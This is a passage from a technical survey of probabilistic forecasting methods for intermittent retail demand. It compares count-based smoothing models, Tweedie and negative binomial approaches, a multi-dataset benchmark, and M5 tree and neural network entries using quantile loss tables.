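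Outdated quantiles do more harm for fast sellers. Suppose a product sells 20 units a day with a standard deviation of 6, in a roughly normal distribution, and the mean rises by 20% to 24. The loss from the old quantiles is then 22% higher than from the correct ones, compared with 3% for the slow seller. Assuming a normal distribution does almost no harm at that volume. Since the M5 score weights products by dollar sales, ARIMA's small lead at product-store level probably comes from products like this one. The calculation also fits the suggestion by Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025), in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, that static models might be preferable for series with a very large share of zeros.

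The M5 series have clearly changed over the years. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues found that the ratio of the empirical median's loss in the test period to its loss on past data averaged 1.84. For a product that sells on fewer than half of its days, the median forecast is zero, so this ratio is average sales in the test period divided by average past sales. The average ratio exaggerates the change, because a few products that used to sell almost nothing can have very large ratios.

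Part of the change is also just product launches. Both studies used the full history, which for some products begins with a stretch of zeros from before the store carried them. If these make up a share $s$ of the history, the empirical quantile at level $\tau$ is really the quantile of the product's sales since launch at level

$$\frac{\tau - s}{1 - s}$$

If a product launched halfway through the history and the zeros before launch are counted, its estimated 0.975 quantile is really the 0.95 quantile of its sales since launch, and its estimated 0.75 quantile is really the median. The product will seem to have drifted even if its sales have been steady since launch. Removing the zeros before the first sale corrects this and takes one line of code.

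If the drift is genuine, the forecaster can use a shorter history, but this makes the top quantiles less accurate. Sales exceed the 0.995 quantile on one day in 200, so a window of eight weeks will usually contain no such day. A long history includes the product's busiest spells. That may be why raw history came second of eleven methods at 0.995 in the 2026 benchmark by Damato, Zambon and colleagues, although in the middle of the distribution it did clearly worse than most models with a moving mean.

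### A comparison for the upper tail

*Product sales probabilistic forecasting* (Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the part of the distribution that determines safety stock. It proposes several new methods that get quantiles from empirical calculations and simulations, and compares them on M5 data with established statistical methods and machine learning. The comparison covers both the accuracy of the forecasts and how well they would have worked for inventory control. Damato, Zambon and colleagues took their five quantile levels from this paper.

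Spiliotis and colleagues concluded that the best method depends on the quantile and the series' characteristics. This agrees with the calculations above, where the same rise in sales worsens the forecast seven times as much for a fast seller as for a slow one. A retailer could reasonably use raw history for its slowest products and a model that follows recent sales for the rest.

Their result on stock control favours simple methods more strongly, as relatively simple empirical estimates that are quick to compute led to better inventory performance than more sophisticated, computer-intensive approaches. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that a lower statistical loss does not always mean lower inventory costs. Pinball loss matches the cost of stocking exactly only in the newsvendor setting,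 which treats each day separately. In a real store, unsold units stay on the shelf for the next day and one delivery may have to last several days, so a method that scores better on daily quantiles can perform worse when used to place orders.

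## Models with distributions made for counts

Several models follow recent sales, as ARIMA does, but do not assume a normal distribution. They keep a running mean, as exponential smoothing does, and use it as the mean of a distribution that cannot go below zero.

### A negative binomial with a moving mean

Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, set out a simple version in a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2012. The mean for the next period comes from the smoothing formula:

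$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_t + \alpha\, y_t$$

Sales $y_t$ then follow a negative binomial distribution with this mean and a variance of $\kappa\mu_t$, where the ratio $\kappa$ is above 1 and stays fixed for the series:

$$P(y_t = y) = \frac{\Gamma(r_t+y)}{\Gamma(r_t)\,y!}\left(\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{r_t}\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{y}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\mu_t}{\kappa-1}$$

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions. For a day without sales, the formula reduces to $\kappa^{-r_t}$.

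The hobby article that sold 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 shows how the fitting works. With a starting mean of 0.4, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a $\kappa$ of 1.5, the model gives a 72% probability to the zero on day one. By day five the mean is 0.35, and the model gives a 5% probability to the two units sold that day. Multiplying the ten daily probabilities gives the likelihood, 0.00014. The software searches for the $\alpha$, $\kappa$ and starting mean that maximize it. With $\alpha$ at zero the likelihood rises to 0.00022, so these ten days don't support updating the mean.

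Only the forecast for the next period can be computed directly from a formula, so Snyder and colleagues simulate the later periods. They draw a sales figure for the first period, update the mean as if that figure had been observed, draw the second period from the new distribution, and continue to the end of the horizon. They repeat this 100,000 times and take each period's quantiles from the simulated values.

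Because the variance is proportional to the mean, sales $h$ days ahead have a variance of $\kappa\mu\,(1+(h-1)\alpha^2)$, which grows with the horizon exactly as it does for ARIMA(0,1,1). The two models differ in the shape of the distribution and in how its width depends on the level of sales.

The simulation has a known defect in that almost every path gets stuck at zero over long horizons, while a few grow large enough to keep the average unchanged. When a path draws many zeros, its mean shrinks, which makes further zeros more likely. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, 28 days without a sale cut the mean to 5% of its starting value. A damped version of the model avoids the problem by pulling the mean back towards a long-run average.

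Snyder and colleagues compared Poisson, negative binomial and hurdle-shifted Poisson distributions on monthly demand for 1,046 car parts. The hurdle-shifted Poisson gives zero its own probability and models the size of a sale as one plus a Poisson number. They fitted the models to 45 months of data and tested them on the next six. The negative binomial with a moving mean did best on logarithmic loss and the discrete ranked probability score, and damping made little difference. Predicting zero for every part gave the lowest absolute error for point forecasts, but would leave the shelves without safety stock.

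Judged by AIC, a static model was adequate for about 60% of the parts, but using AIC to choose a model for each part gave worse forecasts than using the damped negative binomial for all of them. With four years of monthly data, AIC apparently does not reliably identify which parts need a moving mean. Sharing information between parts may help. In *Intermittent demand forecasting for inventory control*, Snyder, Beaumont and Ord (2012) found that a negative binomial smoothing model for many series beat twenty-four other methods on a similar collection of car parts.

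### Seasonal factors from the department

A smoothed mean knows nothing about Saturdays or Easter. The model that de Rezende and colleagues entered in the M5, which had the best score at product-store level, adds them as multipliers. It keeps a level $z_t$ free of seasonal effects and multiplies it by a factor $l_t$ for the day:

$$\mu_t = z_t\, l_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,z_t + \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{l_t}$$

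Suppose the level is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the product sells three units. On a Saturday with a factor of 1.4, dividing sales by the factor gives 2.14, and the level rises to 1.11. On a Tuesday with a factor of 0.8, it gives 3.75, and the level rises to 1.28. The level rises more on Tuesday because the same sales are stronger evidence of growing popularity on a quiet day.

The factor for a day combines multipliers for the month, the weekday, the day of the month and any special event. De Rezende and colleagues calculated these multipliers for each department in each store by dividing average sales on the days in question by average sales on all days, then applied them to every product in that department. A department in one store has about 436 products, so its average Saturday sales are far less noisy than those of a single product that sells once every five days. The drawback is that sunscreen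 and shampoo get the same summer adjustment if they are in the same department.

The team made some choices by hand. When two events fell on one day, it kept the one with the larger past effect, and it raised any factor below 0.01 to 0.01 to keep forecasts from shrinking to zero. It found the other parameters by grid search. It simulated 10,000 paths per series because more paths brought only marginal gains. The model needs a sales history, so it cannot forecast a new product.

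### Letting the spread vary too

Both models above give each series one fixed ratio of variance to mean. Ziel relaxes this with GAMLSS, short for generalised additive models for location, scale and shape. An ordinary regression has one equation, for the mean. GAMLSS has one for each parameter of the distribution:

$$\log \mu = a_0 + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots, \qquad \log \sigma = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

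Here $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ controls the spread, and the inputs $x$ can be anything known on the day of the forecast. The logarithms keep both parameters positive.

Ziel's inputs were a product's recent sales, its average sales over windows of one to eight weeks, its sales a year earlier, the corresponding averages across products and stores, and indicators for weekday, product and store. Ziel left out prices, holidays and SNAP days. To limit computing time, Ziel used two years of data and sorted the products into 100 clusters, each with its own model of roughly 100 coefficients per parameter. A penalty on the size of the coefficients (the lasso) limited overfitting.

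The table gives the average pinball loss at product-store level for seven distributions. These losses are on a different scale from the M5 score. The last column gives the share of clusters in which each distribution did best on an information criterion closely related to AIC.

| Distribution | Average loss | Improvement over ARIMA | Clusters preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (normal) | 0.2299 | | |
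| Poisson | 0.2112 | 8.1% | 1% |
| Geometric | 0.2233 | 2.9% | 0% |
| Negative binomial | 0.2105 | 8.4% | 35% |
| Waring | 0.2386 | −3.8% | 32% |
| Double Poisson | 0.2388 | −3.9% | 0% |
| Generalised Poisson | 0.2116 | 7.9% | 22% |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 0.2220 | 3.4% | 10% |
| Best by criterion in each cluster | 0.2058 | 10.5% | |

The Waring distribution, which has a very long tail, did worse than ARIMA when Ziel used it for every cluster, although it scored best on the criterion in almost a third of them. Choosing the distribution separately for each cluster improved on the negative binomial by another two percentage points.

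With a moving mean, the Poisson scored within 0.3% of the negative binomial. This is surprising because nearly all M5 series have a variance above their mean, and a static Poisson distribution scored far worse than empirical quantiles in Kolassa's re-run. Part of the explanation is probably that a static distribution must treat the difference between Saturdays and Tuesdays as random, while a moving mean accounts for it and leaves less variance unexplained. The nine-level average also gives little weight to the upper tail, where the Poisson is weakest.

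Ziel mainly criticized the gradient boosting programs that dominated the M5. They mostly fit only the mean of each forecast, and their loss functions imply a fixed rule for the rest of the distribution. Squared error implies a normal distribution with constant variance, and Poisson loss implies a variance equal to the mean. The Tweedie loss that several leading teams used allows more variance, but with one dispersion setting for all products, stores and days, which Ziel calls "rather unrealistic". For example, a toothpaste might sell one tube on most days, while a party snack sells twelve packs on one day in twelve. Both average about one unit a day, so such a model gives them nearly the same distribution.

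Errors in the fitted mean distort the estimate of the spread. If the true mean is 3 and the model has fitted 1, the average squared distance from the fitted mean is 4 more than the true variance. Ziel therefore expects a well-regularised model to be simpler for the spread than for the mean.

### Separating whether from how much

Croston's method gives only a point forecast. iETS, the intermittent exponential smoothing model of Svetunkov and Boylan (2023), in *iETS*, turns Croston's split between size and timing into a full distribution. As Svetunkov (2026), in *oes()*, writes it, sales are a product of two variables:

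$$y_t = o_t\, z_t, \qquad o_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_t)$$

The occurrence $o_t$ is 1 if the product sells and 0 if it does not, and the size $z_t$ follows its own exponential smoothing model. The software offers five models for $p_t$, the probability of a sale. The first keeps it fixed, the second smooths the zeros and ones directly, the third tracks the odds of a sale, the fourth tracks the odds against a sale (the closest to Croston's method), and the fifth, the most general, tracks two quantities at once. On artificial data whose average rises from 0.25 to 5 units, the second model had an AIC of 402, compared with 424 for the fixed probability.

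The split makes the quantiles easy to reason about. Sales stay at zero with probability $1-p$, so any quantile at or below that level is zero. Above it, the $\tau$ quantile of sales is the quantile of the size distribution at level

$$1 - \frac{1-\tau}{p}$$

If a product sells on 30% of days, the 0.975 quantile of its daily sales is the 0.917 quantile of its sales on the days it sells. If it sells on 10% of days, the 0.975 quantile is the 0.75 quantile of those sales, and if it sells on 2% of days, the 0.975 quantile is zero.

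The weakness is that sizes are observed only on days with a sale. For the hobby article that is three days in ten, and a size model has to estimate its upper tail from those days. iETS also assumes that occurrence and size are independent, although other research has found them correlated.

The results of iETS depend a good deal on the set-up. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani ran it on 29,003 M5 series and got a scaled loss of 3.23 at the 0.99 quantile, against 1.25 for empirical quantiles. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues ran it on all 30,490 series and got 1.39, against 1.24. The loss for empirical quantiles hardly changed, so most of the difference must come from the version or settings of iETS rather than the data. In both studies, iETS beat empirical quantiles at the median and lost to them at the 0.99 quantile.

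### The Tweedie distribution

The Tweedie distribution puts a lump of probability at zero and a continuous long tail above it, without needing a separate model for each. It describes the total of a random number of purchases, where the number is Poisson and each purchase has a gamma-distributed size. Its variance follows a power of the mean:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \phi\,\mu^{\rho}, \qquad 1 < \rho < 2$$

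No purchases means no sales, so the probability of zero is

$$P(Y=0) = \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^{2-\rho}}{\phi\,(2-\rho)}\right)$$

The power $\rho$ determines how much of the variance comes from days without sales. With a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.25, the probability of zero is 57% if $\rho$ is 1.2, 41% if it is 1.5 and 11% if it is 1.8. In a negative binomial, the mean and variance fix the probability of zero, which is 52% for these values.

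The models also make different predictions when a product becomes more popular. The table shows the effect of raising the mean from 1, where the variance is 2.25, to 3, with all other parameters fixed.

| Model | Variance at a mean of 3 | Probability of zero at a mean of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.25 | |
| Negative binomial, fixed ratio $\kappa$ | 6.75 | 14% |
| Tweedie, $\rho$ = 1.3 | 9.4 | 25% |
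| Negative binomial, fixed $r$ | 14.25 | 29% |

De Rezende's and Snyder's models use a fixed ratio of variance to mean, which gives a 0.975 quantile of nine units. ARIMA gives 5.9, and a negative binomial with fixed $r$ gives 13. A Tweedie model can estimate from the data whether a product is closer to the fixed-ratio or the fixed-$r$ case.

TweedieGP, the model of Damato, Azzimonti and Corani, combines the Tweedie distribution with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. A function that keeps values positive converts the curve into the mean for each day. Fitting the model to past sales gives a range of plausible curves instead of a single level. To forecast, the model repeats two steps 50,000 times: it draws a curve, then draws sales from the Tweedie distribution around it. Uncertainty about the level therefore widens the forecast. If the data show no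 change in level over time, the plausible curves flatten and the model becomes almost static.

The table gives the scaled losses on the 29,003 M5 series, where 1 is the loss of the empirical quantiles on past data.

| Method | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | 1.88 | 1.74 | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian process, negative binomial | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
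| Gaussian process, Tweedie | 1.79 | 1.46 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Gaussian process, simplified Tweedie | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.37 |

Moving the mean cut the loss by 5% to 18%, while replacing the negative binomial with the Tweedie changed it by at most 3%. The last row uses the likelihood implied by the Tweedie loss in boosting software, which fixes the dispersion at 1 and drops a factor that is slow to compute. This shortcut barely changes the loss at the median but raises it by 18% at the 0.99 quantile, which supports Ziel's complaint as it applies to safety stock. The Gaussian process is slow for this field, taking about two seconds per M5 series, or 18 hours for all of them on one processor.

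TWEES, from Damato, Zambon and colleagues, replaces the Gaussian process with two damped smoothing formulas, one for the mean $\mu_t$ and one for the probability of a sale $\pi_t$. It then sets the dispersion so that the Tweedie's probability of zero equals $1-\pi_t$:

$$\phi_t = \frac{\mu_t^{2-\rho}}{(2-\rho)\,\bigl(-\log(1-\pi_t)\bigr)}$$

When mean daily sales are 1 and $\rho$ is 1.3, a product that sells on 48% of days has a variance of 2.2, while one that sells on only 25% of days has a variance of 5.0 because it sells more units on those days. Unlike iETS, TWEES updates its mean every day, including days without a sale. An earlier version that smoothed only the mean did worse.

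### Eleven methods on four datasets

Damato, Zambon and colleagues published TWEES in September 2026 with a benchmark that runs eleven local methods through the same R package, *fable.intermittent*.

- The two static methods are empirical quantiles and a distribution chosen for each series from five candidates.
- Two bootstraps build forecasts by resampling past sales. One decides whether the product sells with a two-state Markov chain, in which today's chance of a sale depends on whether there was one yesterday. The other resamples the gaps between sales.
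- Two Bayesian models from 1989 update a probability distribution for the parameters after each observation, one with Poisson and one with negative binomial sales.
- Three smoothing models use hurdle-shifted Poisson, negative binomial and Tweedie distributions.
- Two models use ARMA(1,1), an ARIMA model with one past value, one past error and no differencing, and assume normal errors. The Markov Walk adds a two-state process for whether the product sells. Non-negative ARMA constrains the mean to stay positive. Both set negative quantiles to zero.

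The datasets are 280 M5 series, daily sales of 118 pasta products, monthly demand for 3,000 car parts and monthly demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts. Each method forecast the last two test windows of each series, using only the data before each window. The windows were 28 days long for the daily series, six months for the car parts and twelve months for the aircraft parts. The two M5 windows together cover 29 February to 24 April 2016. The scores are scaled as in the M5, then averaged over the windows and over the series with equal weights.

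**M5 sample (280 daily series, 51% zeros)**

| Method | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.835 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | 0.631 | 0.769 | 0.716 | 0.276 | 0.078 |
| Fitted distribution | 0.632 | 0.768 | 0.717 | 0.284 | 0.079 |
| Markov chain bootstrap | 0.620 | 0.740 | 0.693 | 0.271 | 0.082 |
| Gap bootstrap | 0.605 | 0.701 | 0.646 | 0.235 | 0.071 |
| Bayesian Poisson | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.683 | 0.364 | 0.184 |
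| Bayesian negative binomial | 0.568 | 0.640 | 0.613 | 0.289 | 0.143 |
| Hurdle Poisson smoothing | 0.575 | 0.644 | 0.606 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Negative binomial smoothing | 0.575 | 0.651 | 0.617 | 0.264 | 0.101 |
| TWEES | 0.570 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.239 | 0.084 |
| Markov Walk | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.351 | 0.207 |
| Non-negative ARMA | 0.653 | 0.776 | 0.703 | 0.338 | 0.200 |

TWEES had a loss 10% lower than that of empirical quantiles at the median and about 15% lower at the 0.75 and 0.835 levels. Empirical quantiles, which benefit from the long history, did better at 0.995, with a loss of 0.078 against 0.084 for TWEES. The gap bootstrap, which also draws on the actual sizes of past sales, had the lowest loss at 0.975 and 0.995.

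**Pasta (118 daily series, 24% zeros)**

| Method | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.835 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | 0.404 | 0.415 | 0.369 | 0.146 | 0.052 |
| Fitted distribution | 0.405 | 0.421 | 0.376 | 0.141 | 0.050 |
| Markov chain bootstrap | 0.411 | 0.425 | 0.381 | 0.153 | 0.054 |
| Gap bootstrap | 0.404 | 0.416 | 0.370 | 0.147 | 0.052 |
| Bayesian Poisson | 0.537 | 0.556 | 0.493 | 0.207 | 0.085 |
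| Bayesian negative binomial | 0.411 | 0.430 | 0.380 | 0.158 | 0.066 |
| Hurdle Poisson smoothing | 0.436 | 0.422 | 0.365 | 0.161 | 0.091 |
| Negative binomial smoothing | 0.403 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| TWEES | 0.407 | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.136 | 0.053 |
| Markov Walk | 0.473 | 0.488 | 0.415 | 0.141 | 0.061 |
| Non-negative ARMA | 0.447 | 0.466 | 0.402 | 0.143 | 0.063 |

On the pasta data, a moving mean barely improved the forecasts except at the 0.975 quantile, where the better smoothing models were 7% to 8% ahead of empirical quantiles. Promotions cause many of the spikes in these sales, and a recent average does not show when the next promotion is coming. The dataset records promotions, but none of the eleven methods used that information.

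**Car parts (3,000 monthly series, 22% zeros)**

| Method | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.835 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | 0.434 | 0.409 | 0.350 | 0.146 | 0.100 |
| Fitted distribution | 0.432 | 0.403 | 0.343 | 0.123 | 0.052 |
| Markov chain bootstrap | 0.448 | 0.421 | 0.356 | 0.117 | 0.044 |
| Gap bootstrap | 0.435 | 0.409 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.097 |
| Bayesian Poisson | 0.478 | 0.473 | 0.410 | 0.144 | 0.055 |
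| Bayesian negative binomial | 0.440 | 0.415 | 0.352 | 0.117 | 0.041 |
| Hurdle Poisson smoothing | 0.441 | 0.404 | 0.347 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Negative binomial smoothing | 0.433 | 0.405 | 0.343 | 0.117 | 0.045 |
| TWEES | 0.442 | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.044 |
| Markov Walk | 0.452 | 0.417 | 0.353 | 0.134 | 0.067 |
| Non-negative ARMA | 0.791 | 0.584 | 0.460 | 0.146 | 0.066 |

**Aircraft parts (5,000 monthly series, 90% zeros)**

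| Method | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.835 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Fitted distribution | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.535 | 0.398 | 0.221 |
| Markov chain bootstrap | 0.316 | 0.475 | 0.533 | 0.415 | 0.209 |
| Gap bootstrap | 0.317 | 0.510 | 0.592 | 0.492 | 0.364 |
| Bayesian Poisson | 0.383 | 0.543 | 0.590 | 0.472 | 0.375 |
| Bayesian negative binomial | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.417 | 0.225 |
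| Hurdle Poisson smoothing | 0.316 | 0.475 | 0.539 | 0.396 | 0.241 |
| Negative binomial smoothing | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.533 | 0.407 | 0.215 |
| TWEES | 0.316 | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.406 | 0.221 |
| Markov Walk | 0.536 | 0.798 | 0.749 | 0.429 | 0.309 |
| Non-negative ARMA | 0.549 | 0.805 | 0.754 | 0.429 | 0.309 |

Static methods are hard to beat on central quantiles when history is short or sparse, as with the spare parts. With 12 or 18 months of car-part data, a model has little movement to learn from, and the fitted distribution had the best or joint best loss at the three lower quantile levels. For aircraft parts that sell in one month out of ten, the median is zero, so a model cannot improve on a median forecast of zero.

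Negative binomial smoothing and TWEES had the most consistent rankings, each falling outside the top five only once across the twenty combinations of dataset and quantile. The gap bootstrap ranked first at the 0.995 quantile on the M5 sample but second last on the aircraft parts, which have only a handful of past sales to resample. The Poisson-based models had thin upper tails, and using a moving mean did not fix this.

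The two ARMA models ranked between eighth and eleventh at the three lower levels on every dataset, though their mean forecasts were often good. On the aircraft parts, the Markov Walk was among the best methods by squared error, but its median loss was 70% above that of the tied leaders. This is because the median of a normal distribution equals its mean. If a product sells nothing on a share $s$ of days and more than the mean on the rest, forecasting the mean instead of zero multiplies the median loss by $2s$. With 90% zeros the factor is 1.8, close to the 1.70 and 1.74 in the table.

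Non-negative ARMA's very poor result on car parts has a different cause, since its squared-error score there was also nearly twice that of the other methods. The most likely cause is its seasonal adjustment, which has to estimate a factor for each calendar month from at most 18 months of data. The Markov Walk, which has no seasonal adjustment, did not have this problem.

### Reconciling the two ARMA results

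At product-store level in the M5, ARIMA's loss was about 2% lower than that of the best static methods. On the M5 sample in the 2026 benchmark, the average loss over the five quantiles was 8% higher for non-negative ARMA and 12% higher for the Markov Walk than for empirical quantiles. The results agree that good count models with a moving mean beat models with normal errors, but they conflict on whether the normal models beat forecasts taken directly from past sales.

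The small sample of 280 series does not explain the result. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues ran the Markov Walk on all 30,490 M5 series and found the same pattern. Its scaled loss was 2.00 at the median, against 1.84 for empirical quantiles, and 3.00 against 1.24 at the 0.99 quantile. If anything, the small sample favors ARMA, because its products sell more often than M5 products in general.

Dollar weights probably matter most. If one product sells a single unit every five days and another sells 20 units a day at the same price, the M5 score gives the second product 100 times the weight of the first, while the benchmark counts them equally. For the slow product, using the median of the normal distribution raises the loss by 60%. For the fast one, the normal distribution is nearly right, and following changes in the level helps a lot. An average that gives more weight to fast sellers will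 therefore favour ARIMA over raw history, while an equal average will favour raw history. This is consistent with ARIMA's good results in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*, where fast sellers also had more influence on the averages.

The M5 organisers also let software choose ARIMA's orders, including differencing and weekly terms, whereas the benchmark's models have fixed orders and their own additions. This could matter for individual products, but it is unlikely to explain the sample result. Non-negative ARMA's squared-error score on the 280 series was within 2% of TWEES's, so its mean forecasts were sound, and automatic ARIMA would also have put a normal distribution around its own.

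None of these studies scored the same ARIMA forecasts both with and without dollar weights, so the explanation remains an inference. Testing it would take little work, since it needs only the M5 benchmark's existing forecasts and a second average of their scores.

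## Boosted trees and neural networks trained on many series

Most of the count models learn about a product only from its own sales, as ARIMA does, and a slow seller's history contains little data on rare events. The M5 data cover six Easters. A product that sells on one day in five has probably sold on only one of the six Easter Saturdays, which is too little data to estimate its Easter effect. Its department in the same store has about 436 products, which together provide 2,616 Easter Saturday observations. Price effects are hard to estimate for the same reason, because a product whose price changed once in five years offers only one before-and-after comparison.

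De Rezende and colleagues worked around this by calculating seasonal factors for whole departments and applying them to single products. A global model shares information during fitting, because every product's sales help to estimate the same parameters. If ARIMA needs five parameters for each M5 product-store series, it needs 152,450 in total, with 388 days of sales to estimate each one. A single linear regression that predicts each day's sales from the previous 100 days, fitted to all the series together, has 101 coefficients and over half a million product-days to estimate each one.

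A model trained on many series can also forecast a product that has hardly any history, by treating it like other products whose first weeks looked similar. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Amazon used global tree models for this problem in the early 2010s.

### Boosted trees fitted to quantiles

A decision tree sorts cases into groups using yes-or-no questions. Here a case is one product in one store on one day, and the inputs are whatever the forecaster knew beforehand, such as average sales over the previous four weeks, the weekday and whether it is a holiday. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

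To forecast the 0.975 quantile, the software fits the trees with the pinball loss at that level. Suppose it starts with a forecast of five units for every case. One group in the first tree holds slow sellers on ordinary weekdays, and in 97.5% of those cases sales were two units or fewer. The best correction for the group is therefore −3. The software applies only part of it, say a twentieth, which lowers the forecast to 4.85. It then fits the next tree to the remaining errors. If every tree picked the same group, the forecast would reach 2.02 after 100 trees.

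The result resembles an empirical quantile, except that the past days come from many products in similar circumstances instead of one product's whole history. Pooling products helps most at the highest quantiles. Five years of a single series contain about ten days above its 0.995 quantile, but a group of 100,000 similar product-days contains 500.

The drawback is that each quantile needs its own model. Some designs also need a separate model for each day of the horizon, which would mean 252 models for nine quantiles and 28 days.

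Lainder and Wolfinger (2022), in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees*, describe the methods behind the winning M5 Uncertainty entry, which used LightGBM. They warn that boosted trees and neural networks overfit easily when a series drifts, and they credit their results to cross-validation, data augmentation and tuning. According to *Uncertainty 上位の解法*, Japanese notes on the winners' own account, the team used no prices, outside data or product identifiers. It tested inputs one at a time at product-store level and kept those that lowered the error. One input it kept was a product's sales divided by the average sales of its store.

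For validation, the winners held out a whole year at a time and left out the months around the holidays. They ran a separate random search for hyperparameters in each fold and trained on subsamples so that a run took five to ten minutes. Ten or fewer rounds of search were enough at the three product levels. For store and state totals they ran up to 50 rounds, and the best model was several per cent better than the next best.

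Total sales are hard for trees to forecast because they form a single series of only 1,941 days. If average sales were 41,000 units only in one summer, a tree can use that figure to identify the summer and overfit to its sales. A tree also cannot forecast a quantile above the highest value in its training data. The winners addressed these problems with what they called range blending, which changes the sales and the sales-based inputs together so that they cover a wider range. For instance, multiplying both by the same random factor varies the level while preserving the relation between them.

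### Quantiles built from a point forecast

Nasios and Vogklis, who took third prize in the Uncertainty track, started from their entry to the Accuracy track. That entry used about 80 inputs for each product, store and day, including sales 29 to 42 days earlier, rolling averages and standard deviations, events, SNAP days, and summaries of past prices such as the highest, the lowest and the number of different prices. They blended eleven LightGBM models with two kinds of neural network, and LightGBM had three quarters of the weight on the first 27 days. The blend's average error over three validation periods, on the Accuracy track's scale, was 0.549, against 0.589 for the best single component.

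The point forecast served as the median, and multiplying it by a fixed factor gave each of the other quantiles. For total sales, the factor for the 0.975 quantile was 1.078. At the product-store level, the factors were 3.548 for the 0.975 quantile and 0.055 for the 0.025 quantile, so the range extended much further above the median than below it.

One set of factors cannot suit all 30,490 series. For a product with a forecast of one unit, the 0.975 quantile is 3.5, which is a little low for the negative binomial of the running example but plausible. For a forecast of 20 units, it is 71, although the right figure would be about 32 if the standard deviation were 6. Nasios and Vogklis corrected for this at product-store level by mixing in each product's own past sales. Except for the median, their final quantiles were weighted averages of the machine learning forecast multiplied by its factor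 (20%), the empirical quantile of the last 28 days (45%), that of the last year (25%) and weekly quantiles (10%).

Nasios and Vogklis's prize-winning entry took 80% of its product-store quantiles from a static baseline applied to recent data. They say that blending diverse models moved them up almost 90 places and that the correction brought them into the prizes.

Januschowski and colleagues tried another conversion, the Level Set Forecaster. It groups past product-days for which a model made nearly the same point forecast and takes the quantiles of their actual sales. The spread then depends on the size of the forecast, so the product that sells 20 units no longer gets 71. Ziel's objection still applies, since the toothpaste and the party snack would get the same quantiles if they had the same point forecast.

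### Neural networks that output a distribution

Negative binomial smoothing keeps one number for each product, the running mean, and updates it by a fixed rule. DeepAR, a neural network from Amazon, similarly processes a product's recent sales one day at a time, but it keeps a list of numbers and learns the rule for updating them. From that list it calculates the parameters of a distribution for the next day's sales, such as the $r$ and $p$ of a negative binomial. Training uses stretches of sales from all the series to adjust the network's weights, raising the probability it assigns to the actual sales.

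To forecast 28 days, DeepAR simulates sales one day at a time, as the smoothing models do. This is slow in a large network, so users often draw only 200 paths, and the 0.99 quantile then depends on the two or three highest values.

TiDE (Time-series Dense Encoder) forecasts all the days ahead at once, without simulation. It uses ordinary feed-forward layers to compress the recent past into a short list of numbers, then expands that list into distribution parameters for each day. Its computing time grows linearly with the length of the history and the horizon, and it can use known future inputs such as holidays.

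The last step, the distribution head, converts the network's raw outputs into valid parameters. A raw output can be any number, but $r$ must be positive and $p$ must lie between 0 and 1, so the head applies

$$r = \log(1+e^{\tilde r}), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tilde p}}$$

where $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ are the raw outputs. For a Tweedie distribution, the head produces a mean, a dispersion and a power in the same manner. The network therefore gives every product a different spread on every day, which the Tweedie loss in boosting software does not.

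Neural networks also need inputs of similar size, and sparse sales make that difficult. Forecasters usually divide each series by its mean. A product that sells one unit every 50 days has a mean of 0.02, so a sale of one unit would become 50. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues instead divide by the mean of the days with sales, which keeps that sale at 1, and then scale the distribution's parameters back up.

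### Trees and networks on the same M5 series

Januschowski and colleagues compared neural networks with the leading entries of the Uncertainty track at product-store level. The losses in the table are twice the pinball loss per unit sold, and the average covers all nine M5 quantile levels. MQCNN is a neural network that outputs quantiles directly.

| Forecast | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.995 | Average |
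|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.336 |
| Fourth place | 0.713 | 0.711 | 0.193 | 0.062 | 0.347 |
| DeepAR, negative binomial | 0.705 | 0.699 | 0.202 | 0.074 | 0.347 |
| MQCNN | 0.712 | 0.709 | 0.213 | 0.084 | 0.351 |
| Third place | 0.747 | 0.695 | 0.193 | 0.074 | 0.354 |
| Level Set Forecaster | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.218 | 0.086 | 0.356 |
| Runner-up | 0.690 | 0.722 | 0.197 | 0.077 | 0.357 |
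| Fifth place | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.361 |
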